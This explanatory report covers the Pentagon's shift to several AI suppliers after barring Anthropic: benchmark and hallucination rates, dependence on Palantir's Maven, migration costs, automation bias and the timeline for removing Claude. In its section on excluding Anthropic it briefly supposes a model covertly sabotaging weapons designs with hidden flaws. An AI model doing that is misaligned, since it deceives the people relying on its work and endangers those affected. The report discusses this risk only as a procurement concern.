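A model that guesses more can still be the better choice for someone who has time to check its answers. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 answered the most questions correctly, 68%, but its net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, was 46, against 54 for Gemini 4 Carbon. These figures imply that out of 100 questions, Claude got 68 right and about 22 wrong, while Gemini got about 59 right and 5 wrong. An analyst who checks every fact against a source may prefer Claude for its nine extra correct answers, while a watch officer with no time to check may be better off with Gemini.

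Overall rankings can hide such differences. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra matched Claude Fable 5.1 on its Intelligence Index, which combines many tests, at less than half the cost per task ($3.26 against $7.63). It also found that GPT-6 Astra did better on a test where models have to combine evidence from the text, tables and footnotes of long professional documents, which is closer to reading a stack of reports than a quiz is. GPT-6 Astra met every requirement on 33.2% of the tasks, compared with 26.2% for Claude Fable 5.1.

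The Pentagon should be careful about using published figures to assign jobs to models, though. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it gave the model's hallucination rate as 4.2%, then changed it to 2% within hours, according to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026). Artificial Analysis put the rate at 51%. Both companies can be right because they used different tests. Artificial Analysis asks difficult factual questions and counts only the cases where the model fails. An officer who gives a model the relevant documents may see far fewer fabrications than either company's figure would suggest.

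The figures also go out of date quickly. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had a rate of 92% on the Artificial Analysis test, and the next release lowered it by 41 points. The rate then rose to 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra in November, but this may be because Artificial Analysis had in October removed questions that had become too easy. Anyone who had ruled out OpenAI's models for factual questions because of the 92% rate would have needed to test them again within months.

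Giving each model its own speciality also makes it harder to have a backup. If the Pentagon uses Gemini for facts and ChatGPT for long documents because each does its job better, losing either leaves that job to a worse model, with untested prompts. To get both benefits, the Pentagon would have to keep a second model ready for every important task and practise using it. Michael seemed aware that this was unsettled when he said in March that he wanted to see whether the models would "diverge" or "converge". Specialisation is useful only if they diverge, but divergence also makes backups harder to arrange and the loss of a supplier more damaging.

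### A lead that keeps changing

In September, Michael told reporters at a defence conference that relying on one model had been a mistake "independent of whether we had a dispute" with Anthropic, Vincent reported. If that model had been Gemini or another that "hadn't kept up with the frontier", he said, troops would have had worse tools. He said the leading model changes every month, perhaps every week.

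The Intelligence Index supports the general point. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had the highest score, 51, when Artificial Analysis revised the index, according to *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview then took the lead with 57, four points ahead of Claude Opus 4.6, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. By September OpenAI was level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, and in November OpenAI's newest model entered in second place. A buyer who committed to one company for two years at any of these points would probably have spent part of that time with a weaker model. "Every week" exaggerates how often the overall leader changes, although the order on individual tests may well change that often.

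Changes in which company has the best model matter less on classified networks than Michael's remark suggests. The public can use a new model on the day of its release, but the military has to wait for testing and approval. If a model leads for two months and approval takes four, it will no longer be the best when soldiers get it. The military still gains from having several suppliers, because it can use other companies' models if one company falls behind for a year or two. Michael's Gemini example was about this longer kind of decline, which is the more serious risk.

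Roger Entner, a technology analyst, made the same case to ClearanceJobs after ChatGPT and Grok joined GenAI.mil. He argued that nobody knows which company will have the best models, so it is prudent to work with all of them. That reasoning would also apply to Anthropic, which the Pentagon has banned.

### What several models do not fix

Swapping the model inside Maven leaves the Pentagon dependent on Palantir. Toh and Mullins write that taxpayers funded Maven's development, but Palantir owns the platform and licenses it to the US military and its allies. The platform holds data from military sensors, commercial data brokers and the open web, and the tools that turn this data into proposed targets. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models are only some of those tools. Having three language models to choose from would not help much if Palantir raised its prices, suffered a security breach or got into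 a dispute with the Pentagon.

The Pentagon increased this dependence in March, the same month that Michael promised never to be "single threaded" again. It reportedly made Maven a "program of record", a status that makes the system easier to adopt across the military (Semafor, *Pentagon reportedly adopts Palantir as main AI system*, 2026). There may be good reasons for this, since a single platform gives commanders a shared picture of a battle, and running two rival platforms side by side would be difficult.

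Michael gave a partial answer on All-In, saying that when he took over the AI portfolio he wanted direct contracts with AI companies, "not just through Palantir". He also said that newer defence companies such as Palantir and the weapons maker Anduril would like to become the few dominant suppliers, and that he wanted a second layer of companies trying to displace them. Direct contracts would let the Pentagon use a model outside Maven if Palantir failed, but would not give it a replacement for Maven itself.

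Toh and Mullins want the government to go further and rebuild its own ability to develop and oversee military AI, starting with the data. They accept that this would be slower and more expensive at first. Lock-in also extends beyond language models, and they link to a report on a Navy cloud system that cannot leave Microsoft's Azure without a rebuild. Their proposal would address lock-in more thoroughly than adding suppliers, but it depends on the government hiring and keeping engineers whom AI companies also want.

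Two suppliers can also fail together if their models run in the same cloud. Michael said that Anthropic's model ran in Amazon's government cloud and that Palantir served it to users from there. Amazon also offers OpenAI's models to US agencies. If the Pentagon replaced Claude with an OpenAI model in the same data centres, an Amazon outage would stop the new model just as it would have stopped Claude. The Pentagon could avoid this by spreading its models across several clouds, since Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle all run large ones and are all part of the 1 May agreements. It has not disclosed which models run on which clouds.

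Models from different companies can also make the same mistakes. When Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced its test, it found that all but three models were more likely to answer a difficult question wrongly than correctly. It blamed the companies' shared practice of training and grading models on tests that reward correct answers and do not penalise guesses. The Army War College examiners also found that none of their four models reliably held to a correct answer when challenged.

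This weakens the idea of using one model to check another. Entner suggested a "Council of Models" that would make joint decisions. If two models each gave a wrong answer 10% of the time for unrelated reasons, both would be wrong only 1% of the time, and their disagreement would expose most errors. But if they had learned the same false claim from the same websites, their agreement would falsely reassure the user. Irina Tsukerman, a geopolitical analyst, made a more modest proposal to ClearanceJobs, that analysts should look more closely where models disagree. This is sensible because disagreement is a useful warning, even if agreement is weak evidence that an answer is right.

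### What it costs to run several models

Every additional model needs its own security approval. Grok and ChatGPT are both approved for sensitive unclassified information on GenAI.mil, but ChatGPT took more than six months to arrive there after the February announcement. Security review was probably only part of the delay, because OpenAI was also preparing a military version. Michael said in March that Google had to "build out infrastructure" before it could serve classified networks.

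These reviews conflict with the Pentagon's wish to move fast. *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), from the law firm Holland & Knight, describes three memos the Pentagon issued in January as setting a "wartime-speed" agenda for AI. With three suppliers that each release several models a year, reviewers have roughly three times as many versions to examine as they would with one. The Pentagon could speed up the reviews, hire more reviewers or keep older versions in use for longer, but it has not said publicly which it will do.

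Using several suppliers also multiplies the work of checking prompts. Suppose an office has 200 prompts and its supplier releases four new versions a year. If staff check every prompt after each release, they make 800 checks a year. With three such suppliers, they make 2,400. At ten minutes per check, the work grows from about 133 hours a year to 400. An office can avoid much of this by testing only its important prompts on the backup model, and Verint's experience with Claude suggests that many prompts would work unchanged. But the trial's early results confirmed that using several models takes extra work, since users got better answers when they varied the prompt for each model.

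People also need training. The Pentagon's GenAI.mil task force gives courses, and in July it taught sailors in Hawaii to build AI agents for multi-step tasks. One official told Vincent in September that staff could not submit work unless they had run it through AI at least once, because they had to learn to use AI as "a different skill". Teaching people to notice the mistakes each of three models makes will take longer than teaching them to notice the mistakes of one.

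Another official doubted that the choice of model was the main obstacle. With a personal Claude subscription at home, this official could finish in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. The official said that other programs could not send prompts to GenAI.mil and that it could not work inside an email inbox. The official also could not build agents there, although the Pentagon had announced in May that staff had deployed hundreds of thousands of them. Access may have varied between offices. Connecting the existing models to everyday software would help someone in this position much more than adding a third model to the same chat window.

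The Pentagon does not seem to have published an estimate of these costs. It has said publicly that competition will lower prices, that switching has met less resistance than it expected, and that depending on one model is too dangerous. The last argument is persuasive for work where a failure could kill people. For routine office work, where a day without AI is only an inconvenience, one good model and a contract that is easy to end might be enough.

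### Whether the Pentagon had to exclude Anthropic

In September, Michael separated the problem of relying on one model from the dispute with Anthropic. Relying on one model was a mistake whatever Anthropic did. If the military had reached that conclusion without a dispute, it would have added OpenAI and Google models and kept Claude.

On All-In, host David Friedberg asked Michael why he had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk instead of just moving to other vendors. Michael replied that the declaration was not meant as punishment. He argued that Anthropic's culture and its "constitution", the document that sets out how Claude should behave, gave the model a policy bias. He did not want Lockheed Martin to use such a model to design weapons, because a fault could spread to any part of the defence industry. Boeing could use Claude for commercial jets but not for fighters.

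Hidden sabotage is a different risk from losing a supplier, and having a backup does not solve it. Users notice when a model refuses a task or goes offline, and can switch to another, but they won't know to switch if a model introduces a hidden flaw into a design. Adding suppliers slightly increases this risk. If each of three models had an independent 1% chance of containing hidden sabotage, the chance that at least one did would be about 3%. If the Pentagon had grounds to suspect Anthropic of sabotage, it would be right to remove Claude however many other models it had.

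The government's grounds are weak. It conceded in court that Claude is no riskier than other "black box" models, which left only its distrust of the company. Michael's account also fits poorly with a fear of contamination. When the hosts imagined Amodei calling to apologise and accept all lawful uses, Michael said that this was "what I've always wanted", though he added that Amodei would owe apologies to other people too. A new contract term would have ended the argument over who sets the limits, but it would not have changed Claude's constitution or removed a hidden flaw.

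Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who drafted its policy on autonomous weapons, said in Big Technology Podcast's *Pentagon Insider* (2026) on 4 March that, as far as he could tell, the Pentagon and Anthropic did not disagree about any current or planned project. He described the conflict as "personalities and politics masquerading as a policy dispute", with a breakdown of trust on both sides. If he was right, the Pentagon could have kept Claude for its existing work, such as summarising intelligence, and used other models for anything Anthropic would not allow.

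That arrangement would have answered several of the Pentagon's complaints. Michael objected that a commander might have to phone Amodei for an exception during an attack. With a second model available, the commander could use that instead. Toh and Mullins also quote him as arguing that the military's rules cannot be "in the hands of one private company". With several suppliers, one company's terms limit only the military's use of that company's model.

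The Pentagon still has a reasonable case for refusing a special arrangement. Operators would have to remember which model permits which task, and might choose wrongly under pressure. Other companies might also demand exceptions, leaving the military with different rules for each model. In its War Department statement of 1 May, the Pentagon said it wanted developers that "enable the full and effective use of their capabilities". A customer may insist on that, and this justifies not renewing a contract with Anthropic. Most of Anthropic's defenders would accept that.

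Wanting several AI systems does not by itself justify the supply-chain risk designation, which also keeps contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon. *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider* (Vincent, 2026) reports that seventeen former national-security officials, including former director of national intelligence Avril Haines, called the designation pretextual and retaliatory in a brief of 20 October. They pointed out that the Pentagon had announced it on social media before taking any formal steps. The appeals court had upheld the designation in September, so whether it was wise is now a separate question from whether it is lawful.

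Michael counts four frontier AI companies and says nobody can predict which of them will lead next month. By his reasoning, banning Anthropic means the Pentagon will have to do without the best model whenever Anthropic makes it.

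## Moving military work from Claude to other models

Removing Claude took the Pentagon a little over seven months, although engineers can install an approved model on a classified network in minutes. By early 2026, staff and contractors had written prompts for Claude, automated tasks around it and learned which of its answers to double-check. Officials knew before the ban that replacing it would be hard. In mid-February, one told Axios that "there'll have to be an orderly replacement". A day later, another predicted that Claude would be "an enormous pain in the ass to disentangle", according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026).

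### Why installing a model is the easy part

In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, written in the first week of March, a source close to Palantir said, "It's simple to swap out the models and to install new ones." The swap itself is simple because a program that uses a language model usually sends text to a server where the model runs, and gets text back. Engineers can load a different model onto the server and direct the program to it. The program will then run, but its answers may no longer be good enough for the job.

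The new model first needs security approval. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official who is now a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Scientific American that software changes inside the Pentagon can be "excruciating", and that even installing Microsoft Office takes months. Joe Saunders, chief executive of the government contractor RunSafe Security, said that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months. His estimate appeared in a Reuters report of 19 March, which Air Force Times also ran as *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026).

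That is two to three times the six months Hegseth had allowed. The Pentagon moved much faster with OpenAI, whose models it had deployed by 17 March, according to Michael. This may be partly because Saunders was talking about replacing whole systems, whereas the Pentagon could often put a new model into a system it had already approved. Approval for GenAI.mil was slower, even though the portal handles only unclassified work. ChatGPT arrived there on 31 August "after months of security testing", Patrick Tucker wrote for Defense One.

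Once a model has approval, engineers have to connect it to the software people use. Kahn described Claude on the classified networks as more like a chatbot than an agent working freely. It sat "on top" of existing software and appeared only in certain places. That limited the number of connections, but engineers still had to remove each one separately.

Prompts and workflows, which are series of automated tasks, may also need changes to work with a new model. Suppose a program sends the night's reports to Claude, asks for every ship sighting with its time and position, and puts the results on a map. A new model might find the same ships but write "about 3 p.m." where Claude wrote "1500", or add a polite sentence at the top of the list. A person would hardly notice the difference, but the map program might reject the list or, worse, leave out some of the ships without warning. Somebody would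 then have to find the fault, rewrite the prompt and run it again.

The safest way to check a new model's work is to give it and Claude the same material and compare the answers. Staff could do this only while they still had Claude, so the phase-out period allowed for these comparisons as well as keeping operations going. After Claude's removal, they could compare a new model only with the answers they had saved from Claude.

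### What Palantir and the Pentagon's developers had to rebuild

Maven was one of the harder systems to change because of its prompts and workflows. Palantir had built several of these with Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing software, according to Reuters' *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* (4 March). One of the two sources for this said Palantir would have to replace Claude with another model and rebuild parts of Maven. Reuters could not determine how long that would take. Palantir had good reason to hurry, since its Maven-related contracts with the Pentagon and other security agencies were potentially worth more than $1 billion.

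Claude answered prompts from Maven's users and had helped write some of the system's software. Removing the model would end the first use, but the code it had helped write runs without it, so Palantir may have been able to keep much of that code. If the Pentagon took its own warnings about hidden sabotage literally, though, it would also have to inspect the code Claude had written. Reuters reported no such inspection.

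The Pentagon's own developers lost tools too. Several people told Reuters that staff had used Claude Code widely. A senior official said developers were frustrated to lose it, but thought they should not depend on a single tool. Some had built agents to search vast amounts of data and would lose them in the switch. These agents are more ambitious than the chatbot Kahn described, perhaps because she was talking about operators on classified networks, while Reuters' sources were talking about developers across the Pentagon.

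In some cases, staff initially replaced Claude with manual work. One official said they were querying large datasets by hand again, with tools such as Microsoft Excel. An IT contractor said the department's career IT people thought the decision was stupid and hated it because "they had finally gotten operators comfortable using AI".

A Pentagon technologist said some staff were "slow-rolling" the replacement because they were still using Claude to create workflows. Each new workflow would also have to be moved later. The Pentagon added to the work in March, when it reportedly gave Maven a status that Semafor said would make it easier to adopt across the military. More units could therefore be expected to use Maven while Palantir was changing the model inside it.

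Most staff seem to have eventually complied. An official told Reuters that the change was wasteful, but that staff were complying because "no one wants to end their career over this". This fear may also help explain why the trial met less pushback than the Pentagon expected.

The Pentagon had ordered contractors to report how much they relied on Anthropic's products and to begin phasing them out. Contractors could switch quickly to OpenAI, Google or xAI, or they could remove Claude in a way that would let them restore it quickly if the Pentagon relented. The second option takes more care because the contractor has to build a connection that works with more than one model. The Pentagon needs the same kind of connection if it wants to avoid depending on its next supplier, so a contractor who prepared for Claude's return might also have helped the department.

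The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to delay the move, counting on a settlement before the deadline. The Star reported that other parts of the government were using Anthropic's models by May, so if that agency was outside the Pentagon, waiting may have worked even without a settlement. Within the Pentagon, waiting only reduced the time left to test other models.

### Old habits and new mistakes

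Users also have to adjust to a new model. Each model makes its own kinds of mistakes, and people who have worked with Claude for months know which prompts tend to fail and which answers to double-check. After the change, they may keep checking for Claude's mistakes while the new model makes different ones. Kahn, who studies automation bias, the tendency of people to rely too much on machines, told Scientific American that she worried about "a slightly heightened risk of automation bias in the early stages" of the change.

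A more accurate model could lead to worse work if analysts are used to checking for a different kind of mistake. In a hypothetical example, Claude makes 10 mistakes in 100 summaries, and 8 of them are wrong dates. An analyst who has learned this checks every date and corrects those 8, so 2 mistakes get through. The replacement makes only 6 mistakes in 100 summaries, but 5 are mix-ups between military units with similar names and 1 is a wrong date. The analyst still checks the dates, so he corrects the wrong date and misses the other 5 mistakes.

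| | Mistakes by the model | Caught by checking dates | Left in the finished work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Replacement | 6 | 1 | 5 |

An analyst who now corrects one date instead of eight might reasonably report that the new model is better. A survey of users would record that opinion but miss the confused units. This is a particular risk of judging a replacement by user preference soon after a switch.

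The danger should shrink as people learn the new model's faults. Kahn worded her claim cautiously, and it was a forecast made in March, not a measurement. The Pentagon does not appear to have published error rates from before and after the change. Some users may also have distrusted the new model too much. Someone who resents losing Claude will probably check the new model's answers carefully, which is slow but fairly safe. I would expect more trouble from a user who liked the new model from the first day.

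A simple precaution would be to check a random sample of answers in full for the first few weeks, since checking only where Claude used to go wrong would miss new kinds of mistakes. Units could then share a list of the mistakes they found, so that analysts would not each have to discover them separately.

Scientific American expected the change to be hardest for power users, who had built the most customised workflows and knew Claude's weaknesses well enough to work around them. The Pentagon chose power users for its trial, which gave 25 of them time to find the new models' faults before their daily work depended on those models. The rest of the military would benefit only if someone recorded the faults and passed them on, and the official who described the trial did not mention any plan to do so.

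### The timetable from March to October

Pentagon offices had 180 days, ending on 1 September, to remove Anthropic's products. On 17 March, Cameron Stanley, the chief digital and AI officer, said it would take more than a month to start moving off the Anthropic products in use in the Iran operations, Bloomberg reported. If he was right, that move could not have begun before the second half of April.

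Bloomberg wrote in a 21 May article about the trial, carried by The Star, that the military "relies heavily" on Claude in Maven for classified operations against Iran. By then, 77 of the 180 days had passed.

Meanwhile, the Pentagon was separately expanding GenAI.mil. It added newer Gemini models on 27 April, as Salcedo reported, and ChatGPT and Grok on 31 August, the day before the deadline for removing Claude. The portal is open in principle to more than three million military members, civilian employees and contractors. According to Vincent, the Pentagon's version of ChatGPT, ChatGPT Mil, is meant for document-heavy work in planning, policy, logistics and administration. It began with chat, file handling, projects and custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that users set up for a particular purpose. More features were to follow. A person familiar with OpenAI's work said staff could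 use it to fill out travel forms, for example.

The dispute had ended the plan to add Claude to GenAI.mil, so this expansion did not replace Claude. The new models gave office staff more choice, but nobody could move a classified Maven workflow to the portal. An official who counted progress on GenAI.mil could easily give the impression of progress on Maven.

On 10 September, nine days after the deadline, Michael told reporters that "about 90% has transitioned" and that the Pentagon would finish by the end of the month. He was referring to the classified AI workload, according to *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026), which cites Bloomberg.

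Michael did not explain how he had measured the 90%. He could have been counting systems, users, prompts or something else. If he was counting systems, and the remaining tenth handled half of all requests, only half of the work would have moved. Teams also tend to move the easy cases first, so the last tenth could take more effort than its size suggests. The figure is best read as a senior official's rough estimate that most of the job was done.

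The Pentagon then told the BBC that it had stopped using Anthropic's products, as the BBC reported on 5 October. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean article on the news site iNews24, relayed the report the next day. According to the article, the Pentagon had planned to stop by the end of August but ran late because Claude was part of several systems.

정 put the delay at about two months, but 1 September to 5 October is less than five weeks, and the work may have ended some days before the BBC reported it. One contractor had expected the change to take more than a year, so an overrun of a fifth or less is respectable if the Pentagon's statement was accurate and the replacements worked.

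On 21 October, after Claude's removal, Vincent described the Pentagon and Anthropic as still at an impasse. If the full appeals court reheard the case and ruled for Anthropic, contractors might again be able to use Claude in their work for the Pentagon, but the Pentagon would probably still be free to choose another supplier. Returning to Claude would also involve most of the same steps as moving away from it. The military would presumably want a newer version, which would need approval, and staff would have to check their prompts again.

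### Conflicting accounts of when Maven moved

According to Vincent, Michael said on 10 September, "All of the Maven Smart Systems or Palantir work has been transitioned months ago." But the BBC's sources said that Claude was still in use in Maven in late September.

If Bloomberg's article of 21 May was up to date, Maven was still using Claude then. If "months ago" means at least two months, the move was complete by about 10 July. Palantir would therefore have completed it in the seven weeks between those dates, though it could have done much of the preparation earlier. That is quick for a system that needed partial rebuilding, but possible for a company with so much money at stake.

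The two accounts may describe different things. Michael may have meant that Palantir had made another model the standard in Maven, while some users kept older workflows that still sent prompts to Claude. Commands may also have switched at different times. Or Palantir may have finished its engineering in the summer and left the installation to others.

It is also possible that Michael was wrong to say "all". He had negotiated with Anthropic, written the memo that called it a risk and repeatedly promised an easy transition, so he had an interest in reporting one. The BBC's sources may have had interests of their own, but their claim would be true, and Michael's false, if even one workflow still used Claude. The most likely account is that most of Maven's work moved during the summer and some use of Claude continued into September. That would also fit the explanation that Claude's presence in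 several systems had delayed the end.

The date affects how much weight to give users' comments on the replacements. People who had used a new model in Maven since June would have had time to discover its faults by September, while those still relying on Claude might only have seen a demonstration.

### What people said about the replacements

In the same conversation with reporters, Michael said Maven users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok faster than both. He gave no data and did not say how many users had told him this or what they were doing with the models. Nothing connects his remarks to the 25-user trial.

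He said these users had "seen" the newer versions of ChatGPT, which could mean months of daily work or an afternoon's presentation. They were probably also comparing a new model with an old one. A classified version of Claude does not update itself, and the Pentagon had little reason to test and install new versions of a product it had ordered its staff to remove. Anthropic had meanwhile released Mythos, which some experts considered far ahead of its competitors, as The Star's article noted in May. Given how fast the models improve, users probably did prefer the latest ChatGPT to a Claude from the previous winter, but that is weak evidence of how the two companies' current models compare.

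Grok is plausibly fast, but users notice speed before other qualities. The IT contractor who praised Claude to Reuters in March had complained that Grok often answered the same query inconsistently. xAI may have fixed this by September. If it had not, most users would have missed the problem, because few people repeat a question when the first answer looks fine.

The military's use of OpenAI's tools also reportedly grew. Some growth was inevitable after the Pentagon removed the main alternative on its classified networks, so the increase is weak evidence that users preferred them.

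One official gave Vincent a different account from Michael's, saying that work went about twelve times as fast with Claude at home as on government systems. The official wanted the department to "not oversell where we are in the AI journey". The official's complaints were about missing connections to email and other software, and ChatGPT and Grok had been on GenAI.mil for less than two weeks, so the comparison is weak evidence about the replacement models themselves.

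The comparison was also between two whole working arrangements, of which the model was only one part. If the official connected ChatGPT to the same software at home and also finished in 20 minutes, the model would explain almost none of the gap, but if the work took an hour, Claude would account for some of it. The official did not describe trying this, and the twelvefold estimate comes from one person's memory of unspecified tasks.
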